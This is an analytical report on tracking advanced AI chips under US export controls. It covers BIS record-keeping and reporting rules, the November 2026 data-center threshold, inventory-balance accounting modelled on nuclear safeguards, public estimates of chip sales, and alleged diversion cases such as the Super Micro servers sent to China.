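The EAR also require companies to keep invoices, contracts, shipping documents and correspondence about each transaction. They don't have to send these to BIS, but they must produce them on request. They must keep the records for five years after the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion of the goods, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest.

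BIS told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 to get licenses for A100 and H100 sales to China, and its general license requirements for AI chips took effect on October 21, 2022. A seller may lawfully discard its records of a shipment five years after the export, if no later event extends that period. For a shipment made on October 21, 2022, that date is October 21, 2027. Sellers can therefore start discarding records of the first H100 sales in late 2027.

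A later event can extend the record-keeping period. If a distributor shipped servers in November 2022 and knows that the buyer sent them on to another country in June 2024, it must keep the records until June 2029. Only known events count, so a distributor that never asks what happened to its goods may discard the records sooner.

BIS could prevent much of this loss with little effort. Once BIS has requested a record, the company holding it may not destroy it without written permission, even after five years. A request to the main server builders and distributors before October 2027 would preserve most of the H100 sales history. BIS would have more trouble enforcing such a request against a small reseller abroad.

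### Foundry reports

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended reporting to the start of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to help foundries and packaging companies follow the rules on advanced chips. BIS now presumes that a processor made with an advanced manufacturing process is a restricted data-center chip. The foundry must overcome that presumption before treating the processor as anything else.

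It can do so if it knows the designer is trustworthy. BIS keeps a list of "approved" designers, and others can count as "authorized" if they meet certain criteria, including where they are headquartered. Foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on the advanced chips they make for authorized designers. The designer gives the foundry the necessary information about itself, and the foundry passes it on to BIS.

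These reports don't cover the biggest AI chip companies. Nvidia and AMD are approved designers, so TSMC doesn't have to include their chips. BIS wanted to know more about newer customers, any of which might be ordering chips on behalf of a Chinese company. The reports may help find such a customer, but a government couldn't use them to count Nvidia's H100s.

The November 2026 rule tightened this system. Before then, a foundry or packaging company could also overcome the presumption by showing that the finished chip was too small or simple to be restricted. The National Law Review explains that BIS removed two such routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in certain countries, including the five that now need licenses. A restricted data-center chip from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized now needs a license for any destination. Holland & Knight point out that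 Israeli designers can't become authorized, so any without approval face immediate disruption. More designers will presumably apply for approval, which would give BIS information about them once, but their chips would then drop out of the quarterly reports.

### The 12 million TPP trigger

The main purpose of the November 2026 rule is to restrict chip rentals. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could rent them in another country's data center and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions.

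A supplier now needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from the restricted group. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data center can therefore provide up to 758 H100s without crossing the threshold. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, worth about $30 million at $40,000 per chip. For GB200 systems, at about 40,000 TPP per package, the limit is 300 packages, or slightly more than four racks.

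The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use. A data center with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings that share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centers together.

The method for counting several customers is less clear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit for a single restricted company, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) uses the plural. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s in the same data center, the supplier might need a license under one reading but not the other. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise the counting method in their comments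 to BIS, due by January 19, 2027.

Smaller data centers may need a license under an older provision. It covers chips supplied "for" a restricted company, and BIS now maintains that this always included cases where such a company bought the chips or rented more than half of a data center's computing power. On that reading, a data center with 100 H100s needed a license if a Chinese company rented 60 of them. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Such disclosures would give BIS information about past shipments that it has few other ways to get. But Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about past arrangements can be challenged, and a company that agrees has little reason to disclose.

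Data centers that already provided large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to get a license. Their applications should reveal chips that suppliers delivered years ago. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS didn't define the "significant volume" that triggers the license requirement, although 12 million TPP would be a reasonable guess.

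There is an exemption for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Suppliers that rely on the exemption have to file an online report with BIS.

### Records about a data center's customers

Before shipping chips to a foreign data center, a supplier must now find out how the data center checks its customers. Holland & Knight explain that this includes whether anyone from the restricted group directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. The supplier must keep the information and be able to provide it to BIS.

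If the data center refuses to answer, Katten and Holland & Knight expect BIS to presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman and the National Law Review describe the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A careful supplier would hold the shipment under either reading.

These records fill part of a gap in the export filings, which name the recipient of the chips but not the companies that rent them. But BIS doesn't receive the records routinely, and they describe only the customers a data center had or expected at the time of the sale. A data center could take on a large Chinese customer a month later, and the supplier's file would still be correct.

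Under the rule, suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient that it will need BIS's permission before it starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. The data center's owner or operator is responsible for getting that permission, even if the chips have been running there for years. But the operator doesn't have to confirm regularly that nothing has changed, so BIS will often depend on the operator to report changes.

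### Licenses for five more countries and the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The rule cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five countries. BIS will decide each application on its merits, considering how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

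The words "to or within" matter most for tracking because they extend the license requirement to sales inside a country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would also need a US license to sell servers to a company in Johor, another part of Malaysia. The application would show BIS who will hold the chips next, which US export filings don't cover, though a dishonest reseller wouldn't apply. An in-country transfer means a change of end user or end use, so an owner that moves its servers to another building in Malaysia for the same purpose wouldn't need a license.

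The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, which A&O Shearman traces to a July 2026 rule that gave the country more favorable treatment. The November rule requires a license for the UAE only where the July rule did, and BIS will normally approve applications. According to Holland & Knight, transactions involving only certain preapproved entities are exempt. Shipments between those entities don't produce license applications, so BIS needs another way to learn how large the shipments are.

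### Who files the monthly reports

The licensing exemption in the five countries covers recipients and end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. It applies only if someone files monthly reports under section 743.10, a new section of the EAR.

Law firms disagree about who must report. Katten says the US-headquartered recipients must. A&O Shearman assigns the duty to the exporter. Morrison Foerster assigns it to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning whichever company makes the transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to work out who is responsible.

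Morrison Foerster's reading is the most convincing. The rule's opening summary makes the exemption conditional on reporting but doesn't say who must report. However, the license requirement that the report replaces falls on the company making the transfer, and most of the required information comes from that company's sales records. On this reading, a recipient has to report only if it sends the chips on. For example, a US cloud company that moved servers from its Malaysian data center to one in Thailand would become the reexporter and have to report the move.

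The National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the detailed control-list number, product name and stock-keeping unit (the seller's product code)
- the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. If a server builder delivers 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers to a US company's data center in Malaysia on January 20, 2027, its report to BIS on the 8,000 chips is due by February 1. If a delivery falls on the last day of a month, the report is due by the next business day.

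These reports come closer than any other US duty in force to the registry entry that the tracking proposals need. They include the exact product and the ultimate owner, which export filings lack, but they omit serial numbers, and nobody has to confirm that the goods arrived. They also cover only US-headquartered customers, which BIS considers the least likely to divert chips. For all other customers in the five countries, BIS has only the maximum quantity given in the license application, unless it also requires reports of actual shipments.

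### The end of the Data Center Validated End User program

The same rule abolished a program that would have tracked chips for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the program in October 2024 to speed up exports to trusted data centers. BIS would examine an operator and its site in advance, and suppliers could then ship AI chips there without applying for a license each time.

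In return, the operator had to keep a log of the chips it received and report to BIS every six months. These reports were the closest thing in US law to a regular inventory. If 8,000 chips went to a data center in January and only 7,000 were left in June, a June inventory would show the drop, while a sales report would show only the original delivery. The program covered only data centers that applied and that BIS approved, and an operator planning to resell its chips illegally would have been unlikely to apply.

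The November rule replaced the data-center version of the Validated End User program with controls on particular countries and uses. Monthly reports under the rule record deliveries rather than stock. Suppliers can still use the older, general Validated End User program.

A Commerce Department draft from March 2026 would have required licenses for AI chip exports to almost every country, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. The department withdrew it later that month. Under worldwide licensing, BIS would have learned about planned sales to countries such as Japan and Germany, where most buyers still don't need a license. It would also have had to process many more applications on its old computer systems.

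### Conditions on H200 sales to China

The rules for legal sales to China require a different kind of record. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The bureau now considers each application individually if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

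Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If a company has shipped 300,000 H200s for US use, it may send at most 150,000 to China and Macau.

The company therefore needs a running count of its US sales. This is unusual because none of the export duties covers sales between US companies. If a US reseller quietly exported some of the chips, the count would be too high, which would also raise the limit for China.

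Exporters must also show that the sales won't use up foundry capacity needed for US customers. The Chinese recipient has to check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States and leave again. This also helps with tracking, because it creates a US export filing that a direct shipment would not.

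### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Other governments have records of shipments that never pass through the United States. Taiwan's may be the most valuable, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips there. Exporters in Taiwan need a permit for goods on its list of strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the companies that require particular scrutiny. A permit covers the export from Taiwan but doesn't require the buyer to report a later sale.

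In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of AI chips of US origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, which gives officials much more time than a US export filing does, but the permit doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia. The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026 that, according to the trade minister, data centers will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia sells. If operators have to update these figures regularly, Malaysia could have a better record of installed chips than the United States does.

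Singapore requires permits for strategic goods that leave or pass through the country. Its control list follows multilateral agreements, so a chip that needs a license under US rules doesn't automatically need a permit in Singapore. The government has said it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But it prosecutes companies that lie about who will use the goods, which gives sellers a reason to ask for truthful end-user statements.

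BIS doesn't automatically receive any of these records. To follow a server from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia, it would have to ask three governments, each with its own forms and product codes.

### Which shipments the duties cover

In the table below, "past" means that officials can still obtain records of shipments from several years ago.

| Duty | Past shipments | Current shipments | Planned shipments | After the first sale |
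|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export filings | Yes, for exports from the United States | Yes, shortly before departure | No | Stops |
| License applications | Only what BIS authorized | Only if a condition requires reports | Yes, up to the licensed quantity | Continues if the next transfer also needs a license |
| Five-year record retention | Yes, on request, until the period ends | Yes, on request | Orders and contracts, on request | Each seller keeps only its own records |
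| Foundry reports | No, not before 2025 | Quarterly, for authorized designers | No | Stops when the foundry delivers |
| Records of data-center customers | No, not before November 2026 | Yes, on request | Expected customers only | Stops, but the owner must seek permission for a restricted use |
| Monthly reports for five countries | No, not before November 2026 | Yes, for US-headquartered customers | No | Continues if a later transfer relies on the same exemption |
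| Data Center Validated End User program (abolished) | No, not before approval | Stock reports every six months | No | Continued while the data center held its approval |
| H200 license conditions | Running totals of US and Chinese sales | Yes, against the 50 percent limit | Yes, in the application | The recipient must keep checking its customers |
| Malaysian permits | No, not before July 2025 | Yes, for chips leaving or in transit | 30 days' notice | Covers onward exports, not domestic resale |
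| Taiwanese and Singaporean permits | Yes, for listed goods | Yes, for listed goods | Yes, in the application | Stops once the goods have left |

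## Turning shipment records into a count of chips

BIS can't work out a company's current stock of chips from license applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. To turn shipments into a stock figure, officials would have to keep a running balance for each holder.

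### The balance for one holder

The balance takes two calculations:

Expected stock = opening stock + receipts + returns − shipments − scrap

Unaccounted-for chips = expected stock − counted stock

Receipts are the chips a holder makes or buys. Returns are chips that customers send back. Shipments are all the chips a holder sends to another holder, so when a data center sends a failed chip back to the manufacturer, the data center records a shipment and the manufacturer records a return. The counted stock is the number of chips someone finds by checking the warehouse or the server racks.

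A positive result means chips are missing, and a negative one means the holder has more chips than the records explain, perhaps because it bought some from a seller that doesn't report. Officials also need a separate balance for each chip model. Otherwise a company could sell 700 H100s, buy 700 old A100s, and still end the quarter with the right total.

### A hypothetical quarter with four holders

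Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 chips of one model between October 1 and December 31. It ships 9,000 to a distributor, which sells 4,800 to Buyer A and 3,200 to Buyer B. On December 31, 600 of the distributor's chips are still on a plane.

During the quarter, 40 chips fail, 30 at Buyer A and 10 at Buyer B. The buyers send them straight to the manufacturer and receive 40 replacements from it. The manufacturer scraps 25 of the failed chips and keeps 15 to repair.

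| | Manufacturer | Distributor | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| + Made or received | 10,000 | 8,400 | 4,830 | 3,210 |
| + Returns from customers | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| − Shipments | 9,040 | 8,000 | 30 | 10 |
| − Scrap | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| = Expected stock | 2,975 | 900 | 5,800 | 3,200 |
| Counted stock | 2,975 | 900 | 5,800 | 2,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

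The four holders started with 3,500 chips, gained 10,000 and scrapped 25, so 13,475 should exist. Their four counts add up to 12,175. Of the 1,300 missing, 600 are on the plane and 700 should be at Buyer B. A registry therefore needs a separate line for goods in transit, counting shipments that the seller has reported but the buyer hasn't yet confirmed.

All the holders have to count their chips on the same day. If the manufacturer counted on December 20, before loading the plane, and the distributor counted on January 7, both would count the same 600 chips. The end of a financial quarter can't serve as the common date because companies end their quarters at different times. Nvidia's financial year, for example, ends in late January.

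The warranty replacements don't change each buyer's total, but they can lead to mistakes. If Buyer A reported the 30 replacements but not the 30 failed chips, its expected stock would be 5,830 and 30 chips would appear to be missing.

### Why the manufacturer's balance is not enough

The manufacturer's records in this example are complete and correct, but they don't show that any chips are missing. They would look the same if Buyer B were a front company that had sent all 3,200 chips to China, because a sale to a false end user is still a recorded sale and the manufacturer's balance would still be zero. The gap appears only when someone counts the stock at Buyer B.

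Manufacturers have little legal reason to track chips that far. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does with chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. They aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but nobody requires them to keep count of the chips later holders have.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves a gap of about 50,000. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted the missing GPUs, and some may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

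### Reports from both sides

When officials ask Buyer B about the 700 chips, it could claim to have sold them to another firm, Company C. If only sellers report, that claim brings Buyer B's balance to zero. If Company C must report too, the chips stay on Buyer B's balance unless Company C confirms the purchase. If it does, the chips move to Company C's balance, and officials can visit Company C to count them.

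A smuggler can also register Company C and then Company D, but each false sale needs another company willing to sign for chips it can't show it has. Double reporting catches one dishonest party much more easily than two that cooperate.

If Buyer B and its real customer both stay silent, Buyer B has to submit a false count every quarter to hide the gap, and physical sampling could expose any of those counts.

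Claiming to have scrapped the chips is easier, because no buyer has to confirm it. A registry could close this gap by requiring the recycler to file a report as well.

Many mismatches will be innocent, such as when a seller reports eight 72-chip racks and the buyer reports 576 chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing warehouse receiving reports with shipping manifests, which would catch most quantity errors soon after delivery. They would check a random sample of chips.

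### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has used balances like these for decades. An operator reports the nuclear material that enters and leaves each part of a site, and periodically measures what is there. The IAEA calls the difference between the books and the measurement "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

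MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

When one site ships material to another, both measure it and both report, and inspectors look into any difference between the two figures.

At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because weighing and chemical sampling are slightly inexact and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore calculate how much MUF could come from measurement error alone, and investigate when the actual figure is larger.

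If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its typical measurement error is 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough that it can't rule out a bomb. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 70 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994, and most of that turned out to be residue in the equipment. The IAEA can't rely on accounting alone at such plants, so it also uses seals and cameras.

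Chips are much easier to count because they are separate objects with serial numbers. If everyone reports correctly, the balance is exactly zero. If it isn't, officials can list the missing chips, so a company shouldn't be able to blame ordinary measurement error. A better nuclear comparison is the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, which also have serial numbers and which inspectors count individually. If one is missing, the operator has to explain where it went.

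AI chips are in some ways harder to track than nuclear material, because thousands of companies hold them, while nuclear material sits at a limited number of licensed sites. But a government can tolerate losing track of a few chips, because it takes hundreds or thousands to do much with them.

Nuclear operators begin each accounting period with the amount they measured, so that an old loss isn't counted again. A chip registry should do the same but keep a permanent list of missing serial numbers. Otherwise a reseller could lose 20 chips every quarter, explain each loss as a clerical mistake, and be 160 chips short after two years without a large gap in any one quarter.

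### A 1 percent error in ten million chips

Clerical mistakes will still happen, and the same error rate affects more chips as the registry grows. In a registry of ten million chips, a 1% error rate would mean wrong records for 100,000 chips, enough to fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. If those chips were H100s, they would amount to about 130 times the data-center threshold in the November 2026 rule.

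How much damage a 1 percent error rate does depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Suppose each of ten million entries has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistake is as likely to add a chip as to drop one. The typical error in the total is then

√(10,000,000 × 0.01) ≈ 316 chips

Mistakes with whole racks cause larger errors. If clerks wrongly add or drop 1 percent of racks, at 72 chips each, the total is typically off by about 2,700 chips. But if every mistake omits chips, the total is too low by the full 100,000.

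Errors often skew the figures in one direction. Owners who forget to report scrapped chips make the expected stock too high, while unregistered buyers make the total count too low. A registry should therefore publish its errors by type, since an average error rate of 1 percent doesn't show which figures are too high or too low.

### How outsiders estimate chip sales

Without a registry, researchers have to estimate the number of chips from what companies earn. The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. For Nvidia, the researchers proceed as follows:

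1. They take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-center computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the year ending January 2025.
2. They subtract 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.
3. They divide the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors.
4. They divide each model's revenue by a range of likely prices. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, the range is $25,000 to $32,000.
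5. They repeat the calculation many times with random values from these ranges, which gives a median and a 90 percent confidence interval.

The estimated count depends heavily on the price assumed per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At $40,000 each, the price Harithas gives for leading-edge chips, the same revenue would imply 2.5 million chips.

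Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company, so the researchers estimate how much Google pays Broadcom and divide that by a price per chip, which they estimate from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The results also depend on the mix of TPU versions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip sales records a January 2026 revision that raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their computing power by 36 percent, largely because the researchers now think Google switched to newer versions sooner.

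For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which disagree widely. The research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein projected about 805,000 and 700,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, respectively, for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, although it may include only chips made entirely in China. A fourfold gap between estimates for China's leading AI chip would be a serious problem for anyone verifying an agreement with China.

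Most of the 90 percent intervals extend to a factor of about 1.5 above or below the median, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia's are narrower. For July to September 2024, Epoch AI estimates H100 and H200 sales at 791,000, with a range from 676,000 to 930,000. Even this range for a single quarter spans 254,000 chips, more than the 100,000 in the ten-million example.

### How much computing power exists

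Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. The lower figure assumes that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. So about a fifth of the computing power sold could be absent from server racks even if no chips had been diverted.

The lag comes partly from accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder that still has to assemble and ship the machines. The estimates also leave out the scrap term in the balance equation, so they count every chip sold since 2022 or later, depending on the company, and subtract none that have worn out. The researchers consider this a small error because recent sales are much larger than old ones.

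Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6 times. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates this growth to the year between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The January 2026 edition of the quarterly estimates adds up to roughly 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. A 2.6-fold increase would bring that to a little over 30 million by mid-2026.

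This growth helps a registry that can't recover old sales records. If the total computing power sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, a registry that recorded only the new chips sold that year would already cover 62 percent of the total (1 − 1/2.6). The share from older chips would shrink each year as long as sales kept growing.

Press figures need care because they often leave out the unit. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centers in August 2026, but doesn't specify whether these are physical chips or H100-equivalents.

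### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides the same sales estimates among buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. The researchers split this share using analysts' estimates for each company, then check whether the result fits what the company spent on buildings and equipment. They attribute about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and 9 percent each to Amazon and Google.

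Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting chips they designed themselves, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The US government could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power by requiring stock counts from these five American companies. But front companies and small resellers fall within the other 29 percent, where most of the work of tracking chips would be.

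A registry should expect some double counting, which has already occurred in the ownership estimates. The researchers calculate the "Other" category by subtracting the known owners' chips from the total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip owners reports that until April 2026 they had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. A registry would make the same mistake if it added chips to a buyer's stock without removing them from the seller's.

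These estimates also don't show where the chips are, because a company may put its data centers abroad. Customs data can help. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reports an Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and production data, that the United States received about 72 percent of new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. Customs entries can count a chip more than once, so the shares are probably more reliable for comparing countries than for counting chips.

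### Comparing the estimates with supplier totals

For Nvidia chips through October 2025, Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwells, while Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. (Huang said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting dies, and each chip has two.) The totals, 6.84 million and 7 million, are only 2 percent apart, but Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate is 15 percent below Huang's. The researchers may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or overestimated Blackwell prices.

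The Hopper estimate closely matches Nvidia's total, but it can't serve as an independent check on Nvidia because the researchers adjusted it to fit. Epoch AI discloses that fixing a programming error in January 2026 pushed the estimate above Nvidia's total, and that the researchers then raised their price assumptions to bring it back down.

In January 2026, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million of its Trainium2 AI chips. Epoch AI's central estimate was 2.5 million, based largely on satellite images of data centers and assumptions about what share of the chips those data centers held. In February, Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI adopted in March. Amazon probably knows better than outsiders how many chips it has, but the outside evidence would have looked much the same if it had hidden a million of them.

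A government shouldn't read much into a gap between reported and estimated chip counts if the gap is smaller than the estimate's error range. If a supplier reports 1 million chips and outsiders estimate 1.2 million, the price the outsiders assumed could easily explain the difference. A gap of several times the reported figure would be more significant, especially if it remained after officials had checked units, dates and product mix. They could then ask the supplier for invoices and its customers for stock counts.

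Agreement between the two figures would mainly show that the supplier had not left a large share of its production out of its report. It would not reveal diversion after the sale, because the 3,200 chips sold to a front company produce revenue like any others. Both figures also depend on the supplier's accounts, so the supplier could distort both by concealing the sales and the income.

Records from earlier in the supply chain offer a check that doesn't depend on those accounts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* estimates how much advanced wafer, packaging and memory capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. A government could ask the component makers how much they actually delivered. If they had delivered enough memory for 1.3 million packages and the designer reported making 1 million, the designer would have to show that the memory for the other 300,000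 was unused or went into packages that failed.

Officials could also use a supplier's revenue more precisely than outsiders can. Suppose a company reports selling 350,000 chips in a quarter and earns $14 billion from them, or $40,000 each. If its customers' invoices show an average price of $28,000 per chip, that revenue corresponds to 500,000 chips, and the company would have to explain the 150,000 it didn't report.

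## Where chips leave the recorded supply chain

Most diverted AI chips start out in accurate records. The supplier made the chips, sold them to the company on the invoice and delivered them to the address on the waybill, but the records usually misidentified the organization that would use them. Known cases come from every stage of the supply chain, from the foundry to the data center.

Some of these cases are much better proven than others. In the United States, an indictment is only an accusation, while a guilty plea leads to a conviction for the person who enters it. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List without proving a crime, and suppliers then need a license to sell to that company. In December 2026, GZERO Media put the number of US chip-smuggling prosecutions at roughly six. Much of the other evidence comes from foreign prosecutors, trade records and reporters.

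### A foundry with a hidden customer

In October 2024, researchers examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made the die that does most of its computing. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to an April 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The committee says Sophgo ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, and no court has ruled on the matter. TSMC has faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

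TSMC's records of wafers, dates and deliveries may have been entirely correct, but the recorded end user was false. TSMC was the company best placed to notice, because it had Sophgo's design file and had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei until 2020. The size of the order was another clue, since few Chinese designers could sell three million data-center processors. But the diversion was discovered from a finished Huawei product, after TSMC had delivered the dies.

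A registry that starts listing chips at the test after packaging would probably have missed this case, because loose dies have no labels with serial numbers and Huawei could have them packaged in China. Huawei's later 910C combines two such dies, so three million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors. A stockpile of that size might explain part of the gap between the US estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and analysts' much higher figures.

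BIS introduced foundry reports in January 2025, partly in response to this kind of order. The committee complained that Chinese designers could still avoid the checks by keeping a chip below 30 billion transistors, or by leaving out high-bandwidth memory and staying under a different limit. BIS has since removed two such routes for some designers.

### Super Micro's servers and OBON

The largest criminal case so far concerns servers that Super Micro sold to one customer in Southeast Asia. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, calls the customer "Company-1". Engadget's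 *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a company in Bangkok.

Company-1 claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order, while brokers found the real buyers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. US export filings would have covered American-made servers when they left the country, but not the later shipment to China.

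Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space.

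When Super Micro audited a rented warehouse in August 2025, the servers on display were allegedly non-working replicas, and the real ones were already in China. The Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands of replicas in total. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial number stickers on some of the replicas. An inspector who only compared the stickers with Super Micro's sales records might have found nothing wrong.

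Prosecutors have published images from surveillance footage of the two men at work, but haven't said publicly what first led them to the scheme. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-center space for so many servers, but Nvidia disputes this.

Press reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, while others give $510 million. The two figures measure different things:

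| | About $2.5 billion | At least about $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 and 2025 | Late April to mid-May 2025 |
| What happened | Company-1 bought the servers | Defendants allegedly diverted the servers to China |
| Place of assembly | Many in the United States | All in the United States |

The $510 million is part of the roughly $2.5 billion, so the two shouldn't be added. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of servers went to China over the whole period but haven't published a total. The value diverted through Company-1 could therefore be between $510 million and about $2.5 billion.

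Neither figure is a count of chips. At the earlier price of $320,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, $510 million would buy about 1,600 servers, but Company-1's orders also included newer B200 chips, which cost more. An FBI official mentioned only "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas.

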